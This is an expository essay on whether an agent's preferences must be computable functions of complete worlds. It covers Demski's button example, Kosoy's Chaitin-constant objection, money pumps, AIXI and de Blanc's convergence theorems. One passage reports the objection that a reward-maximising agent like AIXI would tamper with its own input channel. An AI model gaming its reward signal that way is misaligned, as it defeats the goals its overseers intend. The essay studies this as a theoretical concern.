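# Must an agent's preferences be a computable function of complete worlds? Uncomputable and never-finished specifications of value

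## Worlds, utility functions and what it means to compute them

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will happen. It usually describes what an agent wants with a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for better. This leaves open what the outcomes are and whether anyone could compute the numbers. Abram Demski, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, addressed both questions in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020). He described a common set of assumptions, which he called "reductive utility", and argued that a rational agent can do without them. In the discussion below the post, he added that people may keep doing philosophical work on their values indefinitely and never arrive at a finished function. Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the field, replied that she saw little reason to want uncomputable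 utility functions.

An agent rarely knows which outcome an act will bring, so it needs a way to rate acts by their possible outcomes. Suppose a walk in the hills is worth 10 to the walker in sunshine and 2 in rain, while a day at home is worth 6 in any weather. If the chance of sun is 70 per cent, the walk has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, and the walker should go. At 40 per cent, the walk's expected utility drops to 5.2 and home is better. The two options tie at 50 per cent. In the general form given in Lopez-Wild's *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, a gamble is a probability distribution over outcomes, and a rational agent prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

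The mathematical core of the theory, as Lopez-Wild writes in the version published in 2025, is a representation theorem, which links maximising expected utility to a qualitative description of how an agent chooses. If the agent's choices are consistent in the right ways, it acts as if it maximised the expectation of some utility function. The theory does not require the agent to evaluate that function, and it may never do so, which is one reason to ask what computability is supposed to add.

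### The reductive utility view

The view holds that a world is a complete physical configuration of the universe, that a rational agent's preferences are a utility function from worlds to real numbers, and that a computer could evaluate that function.

The reason for the tenet about worlds is ordinary physicalism. If the universe consists of some basic stuff, whether particles, vibrating strings or whatever else physics finds, then everything there is to know about it follows from elementary statements about that stuff, such as that a particle is here or that a field has a certain value there. As Demski sets out the view, no elementary statement follows logically from the others. Any assignment of true and false to these statements therefore describes a possible world, so a world amounts to an infinite string of bits. A belief about tables is then a belief about which strings might be the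 actual world. The philosopher Thomas Nagel called this outlook the "view from nowhere". Demski allows slight departures from it, for example to include beliefs about where in the universe one is.

An agent has access only to its own observations, but making utility a function of worlds allows it to represent preferences about things the agent doesn't observe. In standard reinforcement learning, a method of training an agent by reward, the reward arrives with the observations, and the agent has no stake in anything else. Many preferences are different. A mother who wants her children to be well, and would not be satisfied with cheerful letters from them, cares about something beyond what she sees. However, if utility is a function of worlds, fixing the world also fixes its value, so any moral facts must follow from the physical ones. And if an agent cares about beauty or consciousness but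 worlds are described in terms of quarks, the utility function must contain whatever is needed to identify beauty and consciousness from that description.

Demski reports two reasons for thinking that utility functions are computable, the tenet that matters most to the dispute. The first is that an agent has to use its utility function in calculations. Even an agent that treats the function as a black box and searches for a high score must be able to obtain the scores. The second is that, if a computer could simulate a brain, it is hard to see how the brain could hold a preference that no computer could evaluate. In a later comment, Demski recalls that another researcher prompted the post by making much the same argument around 2019, asking what it could mean for people to have uncomputable utility functions "unless you think the brain is uncomputable". Demski finds it just as natural to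 suppose that beliefs and physical laws are computable. Lopez-Wild's *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* develops the idea about beliefs into a research programme. Critics complain that the Bayesian theory of rational belief is too idealised to describe real agents, but Lopez-Wild argues that computable analysis, the study of what programs can do with real numbers, brings the theory closer to real agents without much loss of generality.

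Neither reason is conclusive. A brain can hold a finite description of something it cannot compute. "I hope this program runs for ever" is an intelligible wish, even though there is no general method for determining whether it will come true. An agent that only has to rank a few available acts may also be able to rely on estimates, without scoring any complete world. Demski concedes that he made the reductive view more extreme than necessary, and that he included computability in it to make several points at once. Someone can consistently hold that utility is a function of worlds and deny that it is computable.

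### What a program can do with an infinite world

No program can read all of an infinite string, so computability is defined in terms of approximations. A utility function U is computable if there is a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer program) that takes any world w and any positive rational number ε as input, reads finitely many bits of w, prints a rational number within ε of U(w), and halts.

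For example, suppose each bit records whether a day goes well. A good first day adds 1/2 to the utility, a good second day 1/4, a good third day 1/8, and so on without end. The program can get within a thousandth of the total by adding up only the first ten days, because all the later days together contribute at most 1/1024.

Every computable utility function is continuous. When the program runs on a world w with precision ε, it halts, so it reads only finitely many bits, all among the first n for some n. On any other world with the same first n bits, it runs identically and prints the same number. Both utilities lie within ε of that number and therefore within 2ε of each other, however much the two worlds differ after that. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, a long enough beginning fixes a world's utility to any requested precision. Continuity rules out some simple wishes, such as the wish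 that somebody press a certain button some day.

A computable utility function on infinite strings of bits is also bounded, meaning that its values all lie between two fixed numbers. The proof uses König's lemma, a theorem about branching trees. Suppose the program is computing utilities to within 1. The finite strings that are too short for it to finish on form a tree, in which each string can continue only with a 0 or a 1. If the tree were infinite, then by König's lemma it would contain an infinite path, which would be a world on which the program never halts. By definition the program halts on every world, so the tree is finite. The program therefore has only finitely many possible outputs, and every utility lies within 1 of one of them. The result can fail if each place in the string can hold any whole number, because the function that returns the first number is then computable but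 unbounded.

Boundedness avoids the St Petersburg paradox. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and receives 2 units of utility if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility (a half times 2, a quarter times 4), so the total is infinite and the player should give up any finite prize for a single game. Because this utility has no upper limit, no program can compute it on strings of coin tosses. Demski notes that a defender of reductive utility can count that as a success, though this holds only if nobody could reasonably have the excluded preferences.

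### Two calculations that never end

The limits on computable functions go back to the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will ever stop. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can do this. Suppose a program H could. Then someone could write a program D that takes a program's text as input and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. D loops forever if H outputs "yes" and halts if H outputs "no". When D runs on its own text, it halts exactly if it does not halt. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

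Running a program can confirm that it halts but can't confirm that it runs forever, since a program still going after a billion steps may stop at the next one. For example, Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and a short program can test these numbers in turn and halt at the first exception. If the conjecture is false, the program will eventually halt, but if it is true, the program will run forever, and we can't establish that by watching it run.

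A calculation that never ends can still have a computable result. Pi is computable, for example, even though its digits never end. One way to calculate it is to add up the series 4 − 4/3 + 4/5 − 4/7 and so on. The running total is alternately above and below pi, so the error is always smaller than the next term. Someone who wants pi to within a thousandth can therefore work out beforehand that two thousand terms are enough, add them up and stop.

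The probability that a random program halts is called Chaitin's constant, after the mathematician Gregory Chaitin. The program is generated by flipping a coin for each bit, in a language in which no complete program is the beginning of another. A given program of k bits has probability 1/2ᵏ, and the constant is the sum of these probabilities over all the programs that halt. Its exact value depends on the language. A computer can approach it from below by running the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps each, then the first three for three, and so on, adding 1/2ᵏ to a total when a program of k bits first halts. The total never falls, and it converges to the constant.

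But nobody can calculate the remaining error. A five-bit program that has run for a trillion steps may still halt and add 1/32. Suppose a method could find, for any k, a stage at which the remaining error was below 1/2ᵏ. Any program of k bits or fewer still running at that stage would then run for ever, because halting would add at least 1/2ᵏ. The method would therefore solve the halting problem for programs of every length, which is impossible.

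A utility function can be continuous and still uncomputable. Suppose a world's utility is Chaitin's constant if its first bit is 1, and zero if its first bit is 0. This function is continuous because the first bit alone determines the utility, but no program can compute Chaitin's constant to every requested precision. Objections to preferences that jump between nearly identical worlds therefore don't automatically apply to every uncomputable preference.

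These grades of access have standard names, which *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) defines for a theory of agents that model themselves as part of the world. A quantity is lower semicomputable if a program can produce a sequence of rational numbers that never decreases and converges to it. It is limit-computable if a program can produce a sequence of rational numbers that converges to it, even if the sequence sometimes decreases. Chaitin's constant is lower semicomputable, and therefore limit-computable, but not computable.

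Some quantities are limit-computable but not computable in any stronger sense. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an example from the theory of prediction. Solomonoff's prior assigns each string the probability that a universal computer fed random bits prints something that begins with that string. A program can approach each of these probabilities from below. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1, however, is the probability of the string followed by a 1, divided by the probability of the string itself. As the program runs, increases in the numerator raise the estimated ratio and increases in the denominator lower it, so the estimate can move in either direction.

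Computation in the limit entered logic in March 1965, in two adjacent papers in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*. In *Limiting recursion*, Gold (1965) considered algorithms that keep guessing forever and solve a problem if, from some point on, every guess is the same correct answer. In *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, Putnam (1965) let a procedure "change its mind" finitely often, without requiring that anyone can tell when it has finished. The halting problem is solvable in this sense by a procedure that answers "no", runs the program, and switches to "yes" if the program stops. Its last answer is right for every program, after at most one change, but someone who still sees "no" cannot tell from the procedure whether that answer is final. For a real number such as Chaitin's constant, the guesses need not settle on one value, as long as they converge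 to the number.

Researchers disagree about how useful a limit-computable quantity is. Leike and Hutter liken a program that computes something in the limit to an anytime algorithm, which a user can stop at any moment for a preliminary answer. The answer will be close if the program has run long enough, but nobody knows how long that is. They accept this for the theory of an ideal agent, but require at least limit computability, because an ordinary computer cannot approximate anything beyond it. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, think limit computability is far too weak for probabilities that people are to reason with. When a program approximates a probability from below, every estimate is a lower bound, but if the probability is only limit-computable, the estimate at any finite stage may be far off in either direction. Statisticians also rely on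 methods that reach their target only in the limit, but Mercier and colleagues reply that those methods come with guarantees about the rate of convergence.

The stricter standard matters a good deal for preferences because an agent has to choose by some date. Suppose act B is worth exactly 0.5 and a program approaches the worth of act A from below. If A is worth more than 0.5, the estimate will eventually pass 0.5 and settle the choice. If A is worth less, the estimate will stay below 0.5 forever, but the agent can never rule out that it will climb past 0.5 later. When both values are only limit-computable, the agent may get no proof, whichever act is better. It can still act on its current estimates, but it can't measure how much it risks by doing so.

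### Three separate questions

Three questions in this dispute are easy to confuse: whether utility is computable on worlds, whether expected values are computable on propositions, and whether the specification of value is ever finished. A proposition here is any claim that may be true or false, such as "it will rain tomorrow", and it can leave almost everything else about the world unspecified.

An agent's expected utility can be computable even when its utility function is not. Suppose a beacon either flashes or stays dark each year, and an agent assigns utility 1 to worlds in which the beacon flashes infinitely often and 0 to all others. Every finite record of flashes is consistent with both kinds of world, so no program can compute the utility from the world. But if the agent believes a fair coin toss decides each year's flash, the probability of infinitely many flashes is 1 after any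 finite record, and so is the expected utility. Other beliefs can make expected utility hard or impossible to compute, and Demski and Kosoy disagree partly about how often this happens.

The obstacle can also lie entirely in the agent's beliefs. Mercier and colleagues study probabilities on the sentences of arithmetic. They require that every theorem of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, receive probability 1, and that the probabilities of two sentences add up when the axioms rule out both being true. They construct limit-computable probabilities that meet these conditions and prove that no program can even approach such probabilities from below, let alone compute them. A bet that pays 1 if a given sentence is true and 0 if it is false has a very simple utility function, but its expected value equals the probability of the sentence, and no program computes those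 probabilities for all sentences. The result assumes an agent that is already certain of every theorem, so it does not apply to agents whose probabilities come to meet these conditions only gradually.

Whether a specification is finished is a separate question from whether it is computable. A line of mathematics defines pi completely, and a few lines define Chaitin's constant once someone has picked a programming language, but only pi is computable. Demski suggests that we lack such a complete definition of human values, and that further thought may always find something to add or correct. Endless revision picks out a definite value only if the revisions converge, and nothing guarantees that they will. If they do converge, and a known program carries them out, then the specification was complete from the start, because the instruction to run that program and take the limit already defines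 the value.

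## A button that must be pressed some day

Demski's *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* gives an example of a simple preference that no program can compute. An agent wants to press a button some day. Its utility is 10 if it presses the button on any day and −10 if it never does. The agent can always wait one more day without losing any utility, but if it waits forever, it ends up 20 units worse off than if it had pressed the button.

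Let the world's string have a 1 for each day on which the agent presses the button and a 0 for every other day. Suppose a program could compute the utility from the string. The all-zero string has utility −10, so to compute it to within 1, the program would have to halt and print a number between −11 and −9 after reading only finitely many bits, say the first 1,000. On the string whose only 1 is in place 1,001, the program would read the same zeros and print the same number, although the utility of that world is 10. So no such program exists, because no finite part of the all-zero string determines its utility. This argument doesn't use Turing's theorem.

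The function is not quite computable. A program that prints −10 until it reads a 1, and then switches to 10, approaches the utility from below and changes its output at most once, so the utility is lower semicomputable in the sense of the previous section.

### Where the button comes from

The button first appeared in a puzzle about whether an agent can trust its later self. Suppose each day's agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will. Today's agent reasons that tomorrow's agent will either press or have a proof that a still later agent will. If it trusts its successor's proofs, it concludes that someone will press later either way, so it doesn't press. Every successor reasons the same way, so nobody ever presses.

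Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Procrastination Paradox*, reports a theorem by Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong about this kind of trust. If every theory in an infinite series extends Peano arithmetic and proves that the next theory is sound, meaning that whatever the next one proves is true, then all the theories have only nonstandard models. These are number systems that contain extra elements larger than every ordinary number 0, 1, 2, and so on. In such a system, "the button is pressed on some day" can be true even though the button is not pressed on any ordinary day.

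Demski instead uses the button to ask whether a rational agent could have this preference at all. He says that his treatment does not address the logical puzzle about self-trust.

### An agent that keeps its expectations up to date

An agent can act without evaluating the whole string. It needs a probability that a press will come and a way to revise that probability as the days go by. Demski's agent starts with probability 1/2 that it will never press, and probability 1/2^(t+1) that its first press comes on day t. The probabilities for the individual days are 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to the other half.

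After n days without a press, either the button will be pressed on a later day, which had a prior probability of 1/2^(n+1), or it will never be pressed, which had a prior probability of 1/2. The chance of a press is now the first number divided by the sum of the two, or 1/(1 + 2ⁿ). A press is worth 10 and its absence −10, so the expected utility is 20/(1 + 2ⁿ) − 10.

| Days without a press | Chance of a press some day | Expected utility |
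|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.33 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 10 | 1/1025 | −9.98 |

Simple arithmetic is enough to produce this table, although no program can compute the utility function behind it. If the agent never presses the button, its expected utility falls towards −10 but never reaches it. Once the agent presses the button, its expected utility jumps to 10 and stays there.

Pressing the button makes 10 certain, and waiting is worth less than 10 as long as the agent has any doubt that it will press later, so it presses on the first day. Suppose instead it had no such doubt, and gave probability 1/2^t to a first press on day t and none to "never". After any number of idle days it would still be certain that it would press later. Waiting would always look exactly as good as pressing, and nothing in its preferences would stop it from waiting forever.

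### Kosoy's random program

Demski's agent has an easy task because its initial probabilities are easy to add up. In a review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Kosoy kept the utility function but changed the agent's beliefs. The agent now believes that someone generates a random program by coin flips before the first day, and that on day n a mechanism presses the button if the program halts after exactly n steps.

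These beliefs are computable in the ordinary sense. In n steps a program can read at most n coin flips, so a computer can run every possible sequence of n flips for n steps and work out the exact probability of any record of the first n days. Kosoy adds that sampling records from this distribution is also easy. But the chance that the mechanism presses the button on some day is the chance that a random program halts, which is Chaitin's constant, Ω. The expected utility is 20Ω − 10, which no program can compute.

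The agent's expectation stays uncomputable however long it waits without seeing a press. Let h be the chance that a random program halts within n steps, which is a fraction a computer can work out. After n days without a press, the chance of a later one is p = (Ω − h)/(1 − h). If p were computable, Ω would be too, because Ω = h + (1 − h)p.

The two examples differ in what the agent knows about the distant future. Demski's agent knows that the chance of a first press after day n is exactly 1/2^(n+1), so it knows how much it leaves out when it stops adding. In Kosoy's example, nobody can calculate how much is left out. An agent that could reach the button itself would press it and would not need to know Ω. But if it had to choose between a sure 4 units and leaving the matter to the random program, it would need to know whether Ω exceeds 0.7. If Ω is below 0.7, the agent can never find that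 out by running programs.

Kosoy asks how often an agent's utility function will be uncomputable while every expectation it needs is computable. Demski's example shows that this can happen, and Kosoy's shows that computable beliefs don't guarantee it. Neither example shows which case is typical.

One way out is to relax the laws of probability. In the discussion below his post, Demski traced difficulties of this kind to countable additivity, the rule that if an event can happen in infinitely many mutually exclusive ways, its probability is the sum of theirs. He pointed out that no agent can enforce this rule by adjusting only finitely many of its beliefs. Without the rule, Kosoy's example requires only that the chance of a press some day be at least as high as the chance of a press by day n, for every n. Any number from Ω to 1 meets that condition, and the agent could choose 1, which is easy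 to compute. But it would then be certain that the button will be pressed, even though many random programs run forever, and it would remain certain however many days passed without a press. Its expectations would be computable, but they would not protect it against endless delay.

### When every day is beaten by the next

Kosoy's other complaint is that a discontinuous utility function may leave an agent with no best policy. Suppose we change the button so that first pressing it on day n has utility 10 − 1/n, while never pressing it still has utility −10. Pressing on day 1 gives 9, and pressing on day 2 gives 9.5. Whatever day the agent picks, the next day is better. Choosing the day at random doesn't help, because the agent could always do better by pressing one day after the day drawn.

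Bartha, Barker and Hájek (2014), in *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, call this pattern "discontinuity at infinity". A series of choices, each apparently justified, converges to a limit whose utility is far below the value that the choices' utilities approach. Here the payoffs of the plans "press on day 1", "press on day 2" and so on approach 10, but the plans themselves approach "never press", whose payoff is −10.

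They also find that agents in such situations are open to a money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one and that together leave it with a sure loss. Suppose a dealer sells the agent permission to postpone pressing the button by a day, and charges half of what each postponement seems to gain. Moving from day n to day n + 1 gains 1/(n(n + 1)), so the first postponement gains 1/2 and costs 1/4, and the second gains 1/6 and costs 1/12. The agent profits from each purchase, but if it makes them all, it pays 1/2 in total, never presses, and ends with −10.5, when it could have had 9 by pressing on the first day.

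Many philosophers treat exposure to a money pump as proof that an agent's preferences are irrational. Bartha and his co-authors resist that conclusion because these preferences have no obvious defect. They examine several remedies, including binding oneself to a plan in advance, and conclude that if the remedies fail, money pump arguments are invalid. An owner of the button who committed to pressing it on day 100 would get 9.99 and avoid the worst outcome, but there would still be no best day to commit to.

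Demski accepts that there may be no best policy and proposes to aim for bounded loss instead. A policy's loss is the gap between its payoff and the level that no policy can exceed, which here is 10. Pressing on day n loses 1/n, so an agent willing to lose at most ε can press on day 1/ε, rounded up to a whole number. It presses on day 10 if ε is 0.1 and on day 1,000 if ε is 0.001. The choice of ε is arbitrary, because a smaller one would always be slightly better, but the agent knows it will lose no more than ε.

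That works because the agent knows how fast the payoffs approach 10. Suppose instead that the payoff for pressing on day n is 10 times the chance that a random program halts within n steps. The agent can compute the payoff for any given day, and the payoffs climb towards 10Ω. To find a day that loses at most ε, whatever ε is, the agent would have to bound the gap between that day's payoff and 10Ω, and no program can do this for every ε. Demski says that bounding loss is harder for utility than for beliefs, and that he has not yet tested his intuition that it can work.

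Agents that must discover by trial how their environment behaves face a further difficulty. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) treats an objective as a function that scores each infinite path through the environment. An objective is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if some algorithm will, with high probability, find a nearly optimal policy from a limited number of trials. The paper proves that every computable objective is PAC-learnable. Uniform continuity is enough if only the number of trials matters, and not whether a program can do the calculations. Yang, Littman and Carbin had shown in 2022 that some objectives of linear temporal logic over an infinite future are not learnable. That logic can express requirements such as "eventually, a press".

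A simple case shows why such an objective is hard to learn. An agent must commit permanently to one of two rooms, each with a button. In one room the button works with some tiny probability at each attempt, and in the other it never works. An agent that keeps trying in the first room will eventually succeed, so that room is worth 10 and the other −10. But for any fixed number of practice attempts, the probability can be so small that they will almost certainly all fail in both rooms. The agent can then only guess, and its expected loss is about 10. Under a computable objective, a success that comes late enough hardly matters, so a limited number of trials can suffice.

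This result favours Kosoy, who finds discontinuous utility functions "strange and poorly motivated". Demski allows them because he wants a theory that covers every preference that is coherent and can't be exploited, so that it doesn't exclude preferences people actually have. He adds that there is no foolproof way to tell whether an agent will put something off forever. If people do have such preferences, he thinks a system that serves them must answer to their judgement, so it is at fault if they look at its behaviour and want the button pressed now.

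### Attempts to describe the problem away

Several readers of Demski's post suspected that the difficulty came from a clumsy description of the world. One proposed using only two outcomes, "pressed at some time" and "never pressed". A program could then look up the utility in a two-row table.

Demski objects that the agent can't observe which of the two outcomes it is in. It sees whether the button is pressed today, and two outcomes are too few to represent that. He also extends the example so that a small set of outcomes is no longer enough. Each day now has its own reward, and all these rewards together count for less than the press. The agent wants as much reward as it can get while still pressing eventually. The reader answered that a real agent can't store its whole history anyway and would keep a running summary. That is a fair point about memory, but the two-row table also moves the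 entire difficulty into the probability of "pressed at some time", which in Kosoy's example is Ω.

Demski considers a subtler repair, which is to change the code so that the first bit of the string indicates whether a press ever comes and the daily record follows. A program can then compute the utility by reading only the first bit. However, the new code also allows a string that begins with 1 and continues with zeros forever. This string describes no possible world, because its first bit indicates a press but its daily record contains none. No program can reliably reject it, because every finite beginning of that string is also the beginning of a valid one.

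Demski challenged his readers to find a code that makes the utility computable, describes every world and contains no invalid strings. No such code exists if a program can also read from a string whether there is a press on any given day. The proof uses the same consequence of König's lemma as the proof that computable utilities are bounded: a program that halts on every infinite string of bits has only finitely many possible outputs. If such a code existed, we could write a program that computes the utility from a string and stops if the answer is close to −10. Otherwise it searches the days in order and prints the first one with a press. The program halts on every string, because every string describes a world and every world worth 10 contains a press. It therefore has only finitely many possible outputs, so there is a latest day it can print. But then the code cannot describe a world whose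 first press comes after that day, which contradicts the assumption that it describes every world.

Some codes meet Demski's three conditions, but each has at least one day whose entry no program can reliably read. Such a code would poorly serve an agent that has to connect its utility function with what it sees each day. Someone who believes in reductive utility has a further reason to reject these codes, because they believe the basic facts of physics already supply the correct description of the world.

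The remaining suggestion is that the universe is finite. A known last day removes both defects, because a program can read the record to the end and return the exact utility, and the agent with rising payoffs has a best policy, which is to press on the last day. But the agent must be certain that the universe ends, because if it gives an endless future any chance, it must also put a value on that future. The practical difficulty also remains if the universe is long enough. If there are a billion days, two worlds can agree on every day but the last and still differ by 20 in utility, so no early part of the record gives even a rough estimate.

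### A payment if a program halts

Nobody has a deep interest in pressing a button, so the example leaves open whether anyone's real preferences are like this. One commenter, who found the demand for computable utility absurd, offered a case that someone could set up today with cryptocurrency. A computer runs some program and pays its owner one unit of utility if the program halts. Wanting that payment seems sensible. But the utility function assigns 1 to programs that halt and 0 to programs that run forever, and by Turing's theorem no program can compute it. This case differs from the button example because the program's text settles whether it will halt, while no finite part of the button's record settles whether a press will come.

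Another participant replied that nobody can build this machine, because it would pay out a bitcoin rather than a unit of utility, and a bitcoin is of little use to someone who dies before the program halts. This reply has some force. If a coin loses half its value to the owner with each year of delay, a computer can find the value of the arrangement to any requested precision by simulating the program for long enough. The preference is uncomputable only for someone who doesn't care when the coin is paid.

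Some wishes do seem to be of that kind. The same commenter imagined living in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules, and preferring that no region of the grid ever produce something that destroys all life there. If utility is continuous, there must be some date, perhaps extremely distant, when a flourishing civilisation could end and still be almost as good as one that never ends. Someone who thinks no such date exists has a discontinuous preference, but not an obviously confused one.

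The commenters also disagreed about what makes a preference somebody's own. The one who proposed the payment held that people's brains may only approximate what they want, and that people can have a preference even if it is hard to optimise. The opponent argued that a computable brain can't hold an uncomputable preference. A third participant pointed out that predicting whether an event will occur is different from working out whether one would prefer it to. That distinction doesn't help somebody decide what to pay for the contract, because if the program comes from coin flips, the fair price is Chaitin's constant, which is uncomputable.

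## Universal agents with utility over whole histories

AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, has beliefs about every environment that a program can describe, whereas the agents in the previous section had beliefs about a single mechanism. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats AIXI as the best-understood theoretical upper limit on machine intelligence. No program can carry out AIXI's calculations, so it is a good test of the claim that a specification of value must be computable.

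AIXI and its environment take turns. At each step the agent chooses an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the history and the action just taken. AIXI gives each environment ν a prior weight of 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν. If the agent takes the actions a, the probability it assigns to receiving the percepts e is the weighted sum over all environments:

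ξ(e | a) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(e | a)

For each available action, AIXI works out the expected total of future rewards, assuming that it will choose as well as possible at every later step. It takes the action with the highest total. It discounts later rewards so that the total stays finite.

Suppose only two programs fit what the agent has seen so far. In both, the right lever always pays 0.9. The left lever has paid 1 on each of three pulls. It will pay 1 forever under the first program, which is 10 bits long, and nothing from now on under the second, which is 12 bits long. The shorter program has four times the weight, so the agent gives it a probability of 0.8. With one pull left, the left lever has an expected payoff of 0.8, so the agent pulls the right one. With three pulls left and no discount, pulling the right lever every time yields 2.7. Trying the left lever once and then using whichever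 has proved better has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1.8 = 2.76, so the agent experiments.

AIXI doesn't always explore enough. Meulemans and colleagues point out that a badly chosen universal prior can keep it from ever converging on the best behaviour, though extra exploration can reduce the problem.

### Why no program can be AIXI

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, traces the obstacle to a 1963 argument by Putnam. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence by giving probabilities, a second program can run the first and always print a bit to which the first gave a probability of at most one half. The resulting sequence is computable, but the first program never learns to predict it. A predictor that learns every computable sequence therefore can't be computable itself.

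Leike and Hutter adapt this argument to agents. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's policy. Then another program could describe an environment that gives no reward as long as the agent follows that policy, and a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first departs from it. This environment is computable, so it has some positive prior weight w. As AIXI follows its policy there, it learns to expect no reward, and the expected value of continuing falls towards zero. The expected value of departing never falls below w, because the environment is consistent with every percept so far and its weight has not fallen. Eventually departing has the higher expected value, so the policy is not optimal, which contradicts the definition of AIXI.

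Neither proof depends on a complicated utility function. AIXI's utility is just the sum of its discounted rewards, and a program can calculate that sum from a history to any requested precision if the discounts are computable.

### From rewards to utilities

A reward signal describes only a narrow part of what an agent might want. Alex Mennen's *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) objects that AIXI can optimise only its own input and, given the chance, would tamper with the input channel instead of making good things happen. Anja's *Universal agents and utility functions* had earlier proposed replacing the rewards with a utility function that assigns a value to every possible future history.

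A utility function over whole histories can express preferences that a running total of rewards can't, but the agent still values only its own actions and observations. Peter de Blanc, who studied such agents mathematically, compared this to caring about one's perception of family and friends rather than the people themselves. The mother in the first section, who would not settle for cheerful letters, has a preference that such a function can't express directly.

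### Expected utilities that do not exist

A St Petersburg gamble has infinite expected utility because its prizes grow as fast as their probabilities shrink. De Blanc proved that an agent with beliefs as broad as AIXI's faces such gambles in every decision if its utility function is unbounded in a way that programs can exploit.

Suppose hypothesis n has probability 1/2ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Whether the expected utility exists then depends on how fast the utilities grow.

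| Utility under hypothesis n | Contributions to the expected utility | Total |
|---|---|---|
| n | 1/2 + 1/2 + 3/8 + 1/4 + … | 2 |
| 2ⁿ | 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + … | Infinite |
| 4ⁿ | 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + … | Infinite |
| 2ⁿ for odd n, −2ⁿ for even n | 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … | None |

The last running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever. The utilities in the first row are also unbounded, but they grow slowly enough for the sum to converge. An agent that considers every computable environment can't rely on such slow growth, because short programs can specify enormous numbers. Changing 10^(10^9) to 10^(10^99) takes one more character. At eight bits a character, that divides the weight of a hypothesis by 256 but multiplies the number by far more.

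De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that feeds whole numbers into an unknown function and receives whole numbers back. The agent has seen finitely many results and gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits them. These probabilities need not be computable, but they must stay above some positive computable function of the position, in a list of programs, of the program that computes each candidate. The agent's utility depends on the number it receives, and the absolute value of the utility is at least as large as some unbounded computable function of that number. Under these assumptions, the series for the expected utility of any untried input does not converge.

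The proof uses a variant of the busy beaver numbers, which measure how much programs of a given size can do before they halt. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs in a fixed list prints before it halts. No computable function f is at least as large as B from some point on. If one were, then f plus a suitable constant would be at least as large as B everywhere. By a standard theorem of computability theory, we could then write a program that computes its own position p in the list, evaluates this bound at p, prints a larger number and halts. That number would be larger than B(p), which contradicts the definition of B.

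De Blanc then turns each program in the list into an environment that reproduces everything the agent has seen so far and returns a number. The absolute value of that number's utility is at least as large as what the program prints. This conversion is mechanical, so a computable function limits how improbable the resulting environments can be. B exceeds that function infinitely often. Infinitely many environments therefore have a utility whose absolute value is at least 1 divided by their probability. Each contributes at least 1, or at most −1, to the sum, so the sum cannot converge. This is true even if the utility function grows very slowly, because the environment returns a larger number. De Blanc concludes that a computable utility function has convergent expectations for such an agent if and only if it is bounded.

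De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the theorem to agents that interact with their environment step by step and have utilities over infinite sequences of perceptions. If the perceptions are bits, every computable utility function is bounded, as the first section showed. A theorem about unbounded computable functions would then apply to no utility function, so De Blanc uses a weaker condition. A utility function is computably unbounded from above if, for any given level, a program can find a finite beginning of a sequence that guarantees a utility above that level. Suppose an agent's utility is n if a lamp first lights on day n, and 0 if it never lights. No program can compute this utility from the sequence, for the same reason as with Demski's button. But a record that ends with the lamp first lighting on day 1,000 guarantees a utility of 1,000.

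With a utility function of this kind, every policy has infinite or undefined expected utility, so an agent that ranks policies by expected utility has no way to choose between them. If the function is also computably unbounded from below, expected utility is always undefined. Experience doesn't solve the problem as long as the condition still holds for the sequences that remain possible, because infinitely many environments agree with any finite record and differ afterwards.

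Even when an agent can recognise that an expectation is infinite, it can be led into a foreseeable loss. Suppose the agent holds a ticket for a St Petersburg game, which it values above any finite prize. The game is certain to pay a finite prize, so whatever the agent wins, it will then trade the prize plus one unit for a new ticket. It ends up with an equivalent ticket and one unit less than it started with. The agent can foresee this, and would do better to pay half a unit to avoid learning the result of the first game.

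De Blanc suggests four ways to avoid this problem. The agent could consider fewer environments. Its utility could depend on more than its perceptions, although the argument may extend to some functions of that kind. Its utility function could be bounded, which he thinks may be the simplest remedy. Finally, its utility function could be uncomputable. For example, the utility of a sequence of perceptions could be its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. De Blanc observes that this function is unbounded but has a finite expectation, because only long and therefore improbable programs can produce complex sequences.

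That escape depends on the prior. In de Blanc's example prior, the i-th program in a list has a weight proportional to 1/2^i. Naming the number i takes at most about 2 log i bits, so the expected complexity is finite. AIXI's weights shrink much more slowly. For each whole number n, there is an environment that spells out n. Its weight is at least about 1/(n(log n)²), and for most n the complexity of its output is at least about log n. Each such n therefore adds at least about 1/(n log n) to the expected complexity. The sum of these terms is infinite, so even this utility function has an infinite expectation under AIXI's prior.

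### Continuity and the existence of a best policy

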